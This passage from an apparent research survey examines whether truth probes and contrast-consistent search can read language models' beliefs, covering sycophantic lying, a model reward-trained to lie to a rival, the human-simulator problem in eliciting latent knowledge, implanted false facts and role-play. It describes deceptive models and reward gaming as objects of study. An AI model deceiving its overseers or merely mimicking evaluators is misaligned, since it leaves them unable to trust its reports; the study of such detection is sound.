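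The labels partly explain the failures. The expectation-inverted set labels true statements as lies, so a probe trained on it should rank ordinary statements backwards, consistent with the result of 0.28, well below chance. The labels in the sycophantic set rest on the assumption that a model that changes its answer still believes the first one. But a model might come to accept a physics professor's answer to a physics question, as a person might. Its new answer would then not be a lie, and a truth probe should not flag it. The model switched less often when it was confident or when its first answer was correct, which fits either explanation.

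Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of the probes. For probe directions w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, they computed

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This formula explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine of the angle between the directions. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on those data and the other's scores correlate closely with it, the other must do well too. The comparison still shows that ordinary angles can mislead. The activations had 8,192 entries but varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes could be nearly perpendicular and still rank sentences in much the same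 way.

Further training also changed the geometry. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the version further trained as a chat assistant. A direction that works in one version of a model may therefore work less well in a later one.

### Prompts and harder sentences

Poulis and colleagues found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question. Ordinary angles can mislead, as the previous result shows, so their transfer tests are better evidence. Probes trained without the question lost accuracy sharply at some layers when it was added, though probes for arithmetic lost less than probes for facts.

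Transfer was also poor for sentences that required the model to keep track of intermediate results. Sentences in one set said, for example, that exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82 on new examples, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city sentences. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not compare these results with the model's own answers. If the model couldn't work out the answers, it may have had no beliefs for a probe to find, so the low scores might not be failures of decoding.

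Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an even stronger dependence on wording, though he was looking for signs that a model recognises an evaluation, not for truth. He paired each of six ways of presenting a prompt as a test with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the task identical. For each of the 36 pairs, he computed a direction as the difference between mean activations under the two wordings. Directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.3749 (about 68 degrees) for directions from different pairs. On four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the "ordinary use" wording moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82.

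Noël points out that researchers build truthfulness directions in the same way, but the problem is probably less severe for truth than in his experiment. His two groups differed specifically in wording, whereas true and false sentences about cities share a template, whose effect largely cancels when researchers subtract one group's mean from the other's. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that some dependence on wording remains.

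Restricting the decoder further may help it transfer. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, as well as its default assistant character. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. Probes that used only the coordinates along these directions transferred better between most pairs of five deception datasets than probes on the whole activation, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The method also helped on five sycophancy datasets, and the broad pattern held on an 8B model.

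Such probes may succeed because they ignore incidental features of each dataset. They seem instead to detect the kind of character the model is playing. This could help catch a deceptive model, but it would not show what the model believes about any particular sentence, since an honest character can be wrong.

### What the labels leave open

If another property coincides with truth throughout the training data, training a probe for that property produces the same probe as training one for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that might coincide with truth, or nearly so, on any set of sentences a person can label. True sentences in such a set are usually also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. They are often more likely to appear in text as well, since people write "Paris is in France" more often than "Paris is in Italy".

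Better data can rule out some of these alternatives. Adding common misconceptions separates truth from popular belief, and adding negated sentences separates it from association between words. But the experimenter must still label the sentences, and can confidently label only those settled by some accepted method. This excludes questions such as whether a higher minimum wage would raise unemployment, where one would most like to know what a model believes. Labels can also be wrong. The scientific facts used in these experiments included the claim that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable. A probe that tracked what textbooks say would do better on that sentence than one that tracked the truth.

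To widen the range of labels, Levinstein and Herrmann suggest telling the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, and labelling "The ball drawn is purple" with 0.4. This would test whether a probe finds intermediate credences, though the labels would still match several other properties, such as the proportion stated in the prompt.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows how labels can fail to separate two properties, in this case a secret value and the value the model should report. In his game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival in every test. He then fitted a linear probe for the secret value using only conversations with the ally, where the two properties match. In conversations with the rival, this probe's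 AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret value was still decodable despite the first probe's low score.

With an ally, the secret value always matches the required answer (the one the model is supposed to give), so the labels fit both equally well. With a rival, the two are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value is an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. The first probe may have tracked the required answer all along. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, probes fitted to conversations with the ally scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the secret value. The same labelling scheme therefore produced decoders that tracked different things in different models.

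Two probes fitted to the same model can also disagree. On one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted to that version with one fitted to another. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with the ally, but on the same conversations with the rival they scored 0.080 and 0.986. Both probes would meet a definition of belief that required only a linear decoder with perfect accuracy on honest conversations, even though their outputs are nearly opposite when the model lies.

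The experiment is limited evidence about belief. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of the input. In versions where the model had to infer the value, none of the models he tested deceived reliably.

### Does a direction trained on every domain satisfy uniformity?

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires one decoding scheme to work across subject matters. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every domain meets the letter of this condition, since one set of weights works everywhere they tested it. But such a probe can exist even if the network has a separate scheme for each domain. Suppose that in domain k the truth-related part of the activation is τ·d_k, and that the directions for different domains are perpendicular. Adding all the directions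 gives w = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K, and for a sentence in domain k

w·(τ·d_k) = τ|d_k|²

which always has the right sign. The network in this example has K unrelated codes for truth, and the experimenter has joined them into one direction. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of this kind, and they also isolated directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in others.

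Success on a domain left out of training would distinguish a shared code from a combination. Uniformity was meant to let researchers use a decoder on open questions, which always means going beyond the training data. The five kinds of truth do well on this stricter test. A probe trained on any one of them works on the others, which is evidence for a shared code, at least for plain statements in one format. Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying fail the test, and adding them to the training data doesn't change that result.

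Including the expectation-inverted set also changes what the joint probe decodes. The probe must mark "Paris is in France" as honest after an ordinary request for a fact, but as a lie after a request to pretend to be dishonest. The model's belief about Paris presumably does not change between the two requests, so the joint probe must be tracking something about how a statement relates to the request. This could be useful for detecting dishonesty, but it is not the same as the model's belief in what the statement says.

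If one direction passed the stricter test, others might too. Ying and colleagues found a direction that worked across all their domains, removed it from the activations and searched again. Repeating this gave them five mutually perpendicular directions, all accurate across domains. The five classify most of the sentences used to find them the same way, but they might classify a new sentence differently. If two of them differed on whether the minimum wage affects unemployment, uniformity would not determine which classification was the model's belief.

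## Decoders trained on consistency instead of labels

Truth probes need labels, which nobody can supply for many of the questions where a probe would be most useful. One alternative is to look, without labels, for a decoder whose outputs are logically consistent. This works less well the more properties other than truth are also consistent.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty in a 2021 report and named it the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that the people asking cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about software that adapts easily to decoders.

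Suppose a network understands programs better than an engineer does. She labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, gets every label right, and fits a decoder to the network's activations. Her labels fit both a decoder that reports what the network takes to be true of each program and one that reports what she would conclude. The two decoders agree on all 1,000 programs and differ only when a program's fault is too subtle for her to find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu used the term "human simulator" for a system that has learned to report what a human would conclude.

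More labels from the same engineer can't distinguish the two decoders, and mistaken labels make the problem worse. If she overlooks one type of fault in 20 of the programs, a decoder that reports the truth matches 98% of her labels and one that simulates her matches all of them, so ordinary training would favour the simulator.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed training a decoder without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. It has four steps.

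1. Write each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Run the network on both texts and record an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Fit a linear probe p that makes the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

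loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second, confidence, penalises a probe for giving both answers probabilities near 0.5. The examples below show the loss for various outputs on one pair.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
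| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The second and third rows show why the loss needs both terms. In each, one term is zero even though the probabilities don't answer the question. The answer for the first row is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, or "yes".

The last row replaces each output in the first row with 1 minus that output. It gives the opposite answer, yet its loss is lower because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this flaw by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Both rows then have a loss of 0.05.

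Even the corrected loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two verdicts means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also described a method that needs no labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts this combined statement in is the false one, provided the network can evaluate conjunctions.

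Without step 3, a probe could reach a loss of zero just by detecting the last word. It would output 1 after every "Yes" and 0 after every "No", and so answer "yes" to everything. Subtracting the averages removes any difference between the two endings that is the same for every question.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested older language models such as T5 and GPT-J. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models themselves answered 67.2% correctly, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%.

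To see whether CCS could recover an answer that a model wasn't giving, the researchers started the prompt with a series of absurdly wrong answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that UnifiedQA knew answers it wasn't giving, though the prefix may simply have confused it, since the researchers found that correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. They did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

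The consistency term may also have contributed little. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. PCA scored 70.1% without using the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

### Any yes-or-no feature can be consistent

Farquhar and colleagues proved that consistency under negation does not single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might be "1 if the question has an even number of letters". Define a probe by

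p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and it answers every question q with h(q).

A logistic probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers intermediate values. It shows that any probe can be changed to match any rule g without changing the corrected loss on any pair. Wherever the probe's answer differs from g, we subtract both of its outputs from 1, so that (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.7).

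The theorems show that such probes exist among all functions, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a given decoder family may not contain them. Many can remain even if the family is restricted to linear probes. Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries and there are 600 contrast pairs. The 1,200 activations will usually be linearly independent apart from the constraints that step 3 imposes. A linear probe can then match any pattern of answers on those 600 questions, except all "yes" or all "no", with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Most such probes would have a high loss on new pairs, because the network doesn't encode most patterns. The remaining candidates are features that a linear probe can read from the network and that reverse between "yes" and "no", which may include truth.

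### Distracting features

To find out which features CCS picks up, Farquhar and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. With the words added, the probes were no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights. PCA also learned to tell the two words apart.

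A probe that detects only the final word, "Banana" or "Shed", can't satisfy the loss, because both halves of a pair end with the same word. The probe has to give opposite outputs for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana", and the reverse for "Shed". Its output is therefore the product of two signs, one for the label and one for the word. A linear decoder can't compute that product from the label and word separately, so Chinchilla's activations must already combine them, for no obvious purpose.

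*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the halves of a pair, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge. Its partial remedy is to sort the activations into clusters first and normalise within each one. This would remove the distraction if the clusters matched "Banana" and "Shed", but it would remove the information about truth if they happened to match the true answers.

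A second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, gave her view of the review, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's view rather than the review's actual sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. PCA mostly predicted the right one.

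In these two experiments, unlike the first one with "Banana", the probe may have been tracking truth, so they are weaker evidence against CCS. "I think it is positive" is a claim about the speaker, who presumably copies Alice like everyone else, so a probe that agreed with Alice could have been tracking whether that sentence was true. The same applies to the third prompt, which ended with a claim about what Alice says. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probe in the second experiment checks only whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end. Their results don't show which reading is correct.

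In the instruction-tuned version of T5, the effect became clear only after Alice stated her opinion about five times. Current chat models might also be less affected by such distractions, but the theorems hold for any model.

### How belief directions respond to context

A network's beliefs should also depend on what it has just read. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested this by placing a premise before a hypothesis. For instance, the hypothesis "The children are wet" might follow a premise describing a picture as "Four children are playing in some water". The text marked the premise as either correct or incorrect. Some of the probes came from a variant of CCS that requires the two activations in a contrast pair to be mirror images of each other, which makes training more stable.

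The table gives the average probability that such probes, trained on texts that included premises, assigned to hypotheses in Llama2-7b. The first dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of school science. The second, SNLI, describes pictures that the model is not given. Without any premise, the averages were 0.50 and 0.51.

| Hypothesis | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|
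| Science, supported by the premise | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Science, contradicted by the premise | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Pictures, supported by the premise | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Pictures, contradicted by the premise | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A premise described as correct in the text moved the probability strongly in the right direction. Describing it as incorrect cancelled most of this effect for science but almost none of it for pictures. The probes for pictures may have detected that water goes with wetness, regardless of how the premise was described, which would resemble the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found when they negated sentences. It seems less likely that the model ignored the word "incorrect" because it relied on its own opinion of the premise, since that would make more sense for science, where the premises are well-known facts, than for a picture the model has never seen.

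Irrelevant premises also shifted these probes' credences. On average, a premise of random characters had more than half the effect of a real premise, and an unrelated premise had about 70–80% of the effect. For probes trained without premises, irrelevant text had about as much effect as relevant text. Credences that shift this much in response to random characters are a poor guide to what follows from the text, so the probes fall well short of meeting the coherence condition on belief.

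The researchers also intervened on the activations of Llama2-13b. In layers 8–14, they moved the activations at the word "correct" after a premise, and at the full stop that followed, along the belief direction towards "false", leaving the text unchanged. When they read the hypothesis using the same direction, supported hypotheses had become less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as one would expect if the model had come to doubt the premise. The largest change was about ten percentage points. A premise's position along the direction therefore has some influence on the positions of related hypotheses, but changing the word in the text had a much larger effect in the smaller model. The experiment measured changes in the probe's readings and did not test whether the model's answers changed.

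### Why stronger logical constraints are not enough

CCS uses only negation, but one could also require verdicts to respect "and", "or" and "if", which would exclude many features. For example, a decoder might judge the claims "A higher minimum wage raises unemployment" (A), "A higher minimum wage raises prices" (B), and "A and B". If negation is the only constraint, the three verdicts can form any of eight patterns. The rule for "and" leaves four, one for each combination of verdicts on A and on B. Further logical rules can't exclude any of these four, since each describes a way the world could be. For n independent claims, 2ⁿ patterns always remain.

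Requiring credences to obey the laws of probability has the same limit. Any assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world yields coherent credences, whether or not anyone holds them.

Representing several such patterns would help a language model predict text. Tracking what is true in the story helps it predict the next line of a detective novel, and tracking what most experts accept helps it predict a textbook. "True", "true in this story" and "true according to most experts" can each be coherent, and a probe for any of them could satisfy every constraint.

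Some of these perspectives fail tests of logical consistency. Suppose one of three experts accepts both A and B, another only A, and the third only B. Most accept A and most accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". Similarly, a story may not settle whether the detective has a brother, so neither answer is true in the story. But a single expert with consistent views would pass such tests, and so would a group of experts who agree.

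Collin Burns suggested that only a few features would be consistent in the required way, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps predict internet text. Even with a short list, researchers would still have to choose from it. They could discard the candidates that get settled questions wrong, which would eliminate the detective story and common superstitions, but not "what a careful human evaluator would conclude", because that gives the right answer wherever a careful human can check. This test might even eliminate the model's own beliefs, if the model is wrong about some of the settled questions.

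### The 2026 impossibility result

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the human-simulator problem. In their framework, an agent is a rule that maps each set of circumstances it might face to a policy for choosing answers. An agent is honest if it always gives the answer that its own model of the world makes most probable. It is robustly capable, relative to a given reward, if its policy earns the highest expected reward in each set of circumstances. During training, an evaluator rewards the agent for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator.

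The main theorem makes three assumptions.

1. The reward depends only on things the developers can observe.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training circumstances but would make some elsewhere.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The strategy may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are best for both goals there. This means an agent that aims to give the evaluator's answer is robustly capable in training, and by the third assumption the strategy might produce it. Outside training, where the evaluator errs, this agent repeats the evaluator's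 errors.

The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Both assumptions make honesty easier to define, so dropping them probably wouldn't help the developers.

The result depends mainly on the third assumption, since it is unsurprising that a strategy that can't distinguish two agents might produce the wrong one. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often they would lead to a simulator. The theorem establishes only that strategies meeting the assumption of indifference can't guarantee an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues summarise it more broadly, as showing that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty.

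A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, like the engineer who overlooks one type of fault. With such an evaluator, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This holds for almost all environments where the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward and the best policy depends on the circumstances.

Neither theorem covers decoders that read activations, because agents in this framework have inputs and answers but no internal layers. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods only as future work. If developers could inspect the internals of two agents with the same behaviour, they might have grounds for preferring one, and their strategy would then no longer be indifferent.

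The argument does apply to fitting a decoder, with the decoder as the system in training, the activation as its input and the engineer's labels as the evaluator's verdicts. If all her labels are right, a decoder for the truth and a decoder for her opinion fit equally well, and a procedure based only on fit may select either. Restricting the decoder family would break the tie if the family contained the first decoder but not the second. But a network that represents both the state of a program and what an engineer would say about it may well represent both linearly, so allowing only linear decoders may not help. The 2026 theorem doesn't apply to CCS, which has no evaluator, but a decoder for the engineer's opinion can still reach the same minimum loss as one for the truth, because her opinion is also a yes-or-no feature.

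## False beliefs and decoder errors

An experimenter who fits a decoder to known facts counts every mismatch between its outputs and those facts as the decoder's error, even though a decoder that correctly reads a network's false belief will also disagree with the facts. Suppose a decoder outputs "true" for "Most cakes bake at 450°F", when the usual temperature is 350°F. The network may believe the wrong temperature, or it may believe the right one and the decoder has misread that belief.

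In the table below, the network has a true belief if it accepts a true sentence or rejects a false one.

| | The sentence is true | The sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder outputs "true" | True belief, read correctly, or false belief, misread | False belief, read correctly, or true belief, misread |
| Decoder outputs "false" | False belief, read correctly, or true belief, misread | True belief, read correctly, or false belief, misread |

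Every cell has two explanations, and the decoder's accuracy can't tell them apart. Let e be the share of sentences about which the network is wrong, and m the share on which the decoder misreads the network. If the two kinds of error occur independently, the share of sentences on which the decoder disagrees with the facts is

e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)

A decoder's accuracy, measured against the truth, doesn't show whether the errors come from the network or the decoder. A decoder with 95% accuracy could decode every belief correctly from a network that is wrong 5% of the time, or it could misread 5% of the beliefs of a network that is never wrong.

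In practice the errors won't be independent, because training on factual labels biases a decoder towards the facts. A decoder with 100% accuracy on those labels may have misread every false belief the network has. The formula also assumes that the network has a belief about every sentence.

Other evidence can help distinguish a false belief from a decoder error. If the network believes the cake sentence, it should write 450°F into a recipe when nobody has mentioned a temperature, and keep to that figure when challenged. Decoders fitted to other data should also output "true", since a quirk of one data set is unlikely to affect them all. The error should also appear somewhere in the training text. If the network writes 350°F instead, and has no apparent reason to mislead anyone, the decoder has probably misread the network's belief.

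### How a state can be wrong

All this assumes that a state inside the network can represent a false sentence as true. Philosophers have found this hard to explain, because information in Dretske's strict sense can't be false. Suppose a state switches on for both true sentences and popular myths. It then carries the information that the sentence is either true or a popular myth, which is always correct, rather than the information that the sentence is true. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Dretske's appeal to an earlier learning period faces the same difficulty if a myth would have switched the state on during that period too.

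Teleological theories appeal to function instead, since a state can fail at its function, but they disagree about where to look for it. Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the system that use the state. On her account, the state's content is the condition that had to hold for those parts to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve them. Karen Neander looks at the part that produces the state and at what selection shaped it to respond to. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. If a lead pellet flies past, the frog's state is false on Millikan's account, because it means something like "food here", but true on Neander's, because it means "small, dark, moving thing here". Nicholas Shea holds that functions can come from learning as well as evolution, and that the state's relation to the world must explain how the system achieves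 its results.

Activations are computed afresh on every input, so any function that training gives them must come from the weights that produce them and the later layers that read them. During a language model's pretraining, changes to those weights persist because they improve next-token prediction. Suppose one of the model's states marks sentences as true, and later layers use the mark to predict how a text continues. On Millikan's approach, the state's content is whatever had to hold for those predictions to succeed. For most text, the writer only had to accept the sentence. If many writers repeat that Napoleon was unusually short, marking this claim as true helps the model predict their text. The state has then performed its function, so on this approach the model has no false belief about Napoleon's height.

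One could reply, in the spirit of Shea's theory, that truth helps explain why the mark is useful, because writers mostly accept what is true. Later training that rewards correct solutions to maths problems or working code strengthens this reply, since those rewards don't depend on what a writer thinks. But the state's function still allows at least two interpretations of its content, "this is true" and "the writer accepts this", and they differ in exactly the cases where the model might be wrong.

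Function also depends on history. A person set the weights of Stepwise by working out the arithmetic, so any function its value c has comes from that person's intentions. If training produced a network with identical weights, c would have a function that came from training. A specification of belief based on function would therefore need a record of how the network was made, as well as the network itself.

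### Implanting false facts by finetuning

Experimenters can test how a decoder handles false beliefs by trying to implant them in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing in January 2025 its application to join BRICS, while others contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

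They compared three methods. The first put the fact into a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation), using the most convincing of 20 candidate prompts. The second, AlphaEdit, changed selected weights to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model further on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 documents from an imaginary world where the fact was true. Another language model wrote these documents, which included news articles and textbook passages.

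To measure generality, the researchers set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the false baking temperature, these included programming a smart oven, advising on safety in bakery kitchens and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and finetuning did well, except on the most absurd facts, but AlphaEdit did poorly.

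The two successful methods, prompting and finetuning, differed in robustness. To test this, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that repeated the implanted claim, or had another model argue with it over four turns. The prompted model often stopped affirming the claim. The finetuned model usually continued to affirm it, unless the claim was egregiously false, and sometimes argued that the other model should accept it too. On a smaller set of claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

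Slocum and colleagues also told an unmodified model to pretend that the fact was true. It answered direct questions as if it were. But in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it gave up the subtle falsehoods and the false claims about past events much more readily than the finetuned model did. This is some evidence that finetuning produced more than a supposition.

For the internal measure, the researchers fitted an ordinary truth probe to general-knowledge questions and applied it to questions about the implanted facts. Complete reversals, in which the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false, were common under both finetuning and prompting, again except for the most egregious facts. The probe therefore gave the same result for a model that kept asserting the falsehood under pressure and for one that dropped it. The prompt may have given the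 model a real belief that it easily lost, or the probe may have detected a supposition rather than a belief, and the result is consistent with both.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for a linear decoder that could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained adversarial probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But when the facts were implanted by synthetic document finetuning, the probes failed on every fact dated after the end of the model's original training data, and on three of the five about earlier events.

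An adversarial probe that classifies an implanted fact as false may be right about the fact but wrong about what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues likewise warn that a model may represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it. The 20 implanted truths guard against a probe that merely detects synthetic training. Even so, Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A model trained on excited news reports of a real but astonishing event might represent that event in a similar way.

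The cases where the probes failed are better evidence of belief, though a non-linear decoder might have succeeded. The false claims in these cases were also the easiest to implant. For events after the original training data, the researchers chose real events that had been surprising, so the unmodified model already found the false versions plausible.

Some of the models did not behave as if they had one consistent belief. One used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The table of verdicts and facts does not cover this case, because it applies only when the model has a single belief for the decoder to read or misread.

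Some finetuned models named the implanted topic when asked which false claim they had recently learned, and did so about as often when asked which true claim they had recently learned. The first answer alone could be mistaken for hidden disbelief, but the models named the topic because so much training on it had made it prominent. The researchers later reduced this effect by changing the training data.

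### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting a tag that stated the relevant fact before each document, and then tested the model on new facts. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it.

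On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user insisted that the trained model was wrong, it backed down more readily than models finetuned on a single fact. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of what looked like belief in the larger model was the model following the tag.

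To look for disbelief that the 8B model didn't express, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" surfaced in its middle layers. These words surfaced strongly when the original model processed an answer that repeated a false fact from the tag. In the trained model, they surfaced no more strongly for false facts than for true ones. The trained model may have believed the false facts, but the lens may also have stopped working on it, since they had fitted the lens to the original model and training might have moved the signal.

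Two comparisons make the second explanation less likely. Models finetuned on one false fact still showed the words when they processed a different false fact, so finetuning does not always hide the signal. The models trained with tags also showed more of the signal when a false statement in the prompt was outside a tag than when it was inside one, though less than the original model did.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose again, but the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief. They point out that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. A decoder-based definition of belief would have the same problem if developers trained a network until the decoder gave the result they wanted.

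### Beliefs held in character

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may assert that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, as physicists then believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether truth probe readings change when a model makes such assertions. They used ten historical figures and five typical characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false, so a decoder that tracked only the facts would treat them alike.

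The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B these roles through prompts, examples in the prompt and two kinds of training. Persona finetuning used 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training used a written description of the character's voice and worldview, followed by training on self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples (here, harmful medical advice) makes a model malicious more generally.

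The probe scores were rescaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The table shows how far the scores for falsehoods rose, how often a model stood by a falsehood when challenged, and how often it later reasoned from one.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
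| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Its probe figure concerns denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, while the misaligned model's behaviour covers a wider range of falsehoods, including ordinary factual errors.

After persona finetuning, the model identified itself as the character in 98% of tests, but the probe scores hardly changed. When challenged, it usually retracted the character's false beliefs, often while staying in character, but it defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted. Judging by both the probe scores and its behaviour, the model seems to have been mostly acting. For individual statements, though, the probe score correlated only weakly with whether the model defended the statement (0.21 on average).

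The result for Open Character Training is harder to interpret. The model defended its falsehoods about as often as the misaligned model did, but its probe scores rose much less. Either it was defending claims it did not believe, or it had acquired false beliefs that the probe mostly missed. Several problems with the probes make it difficult to tell which.

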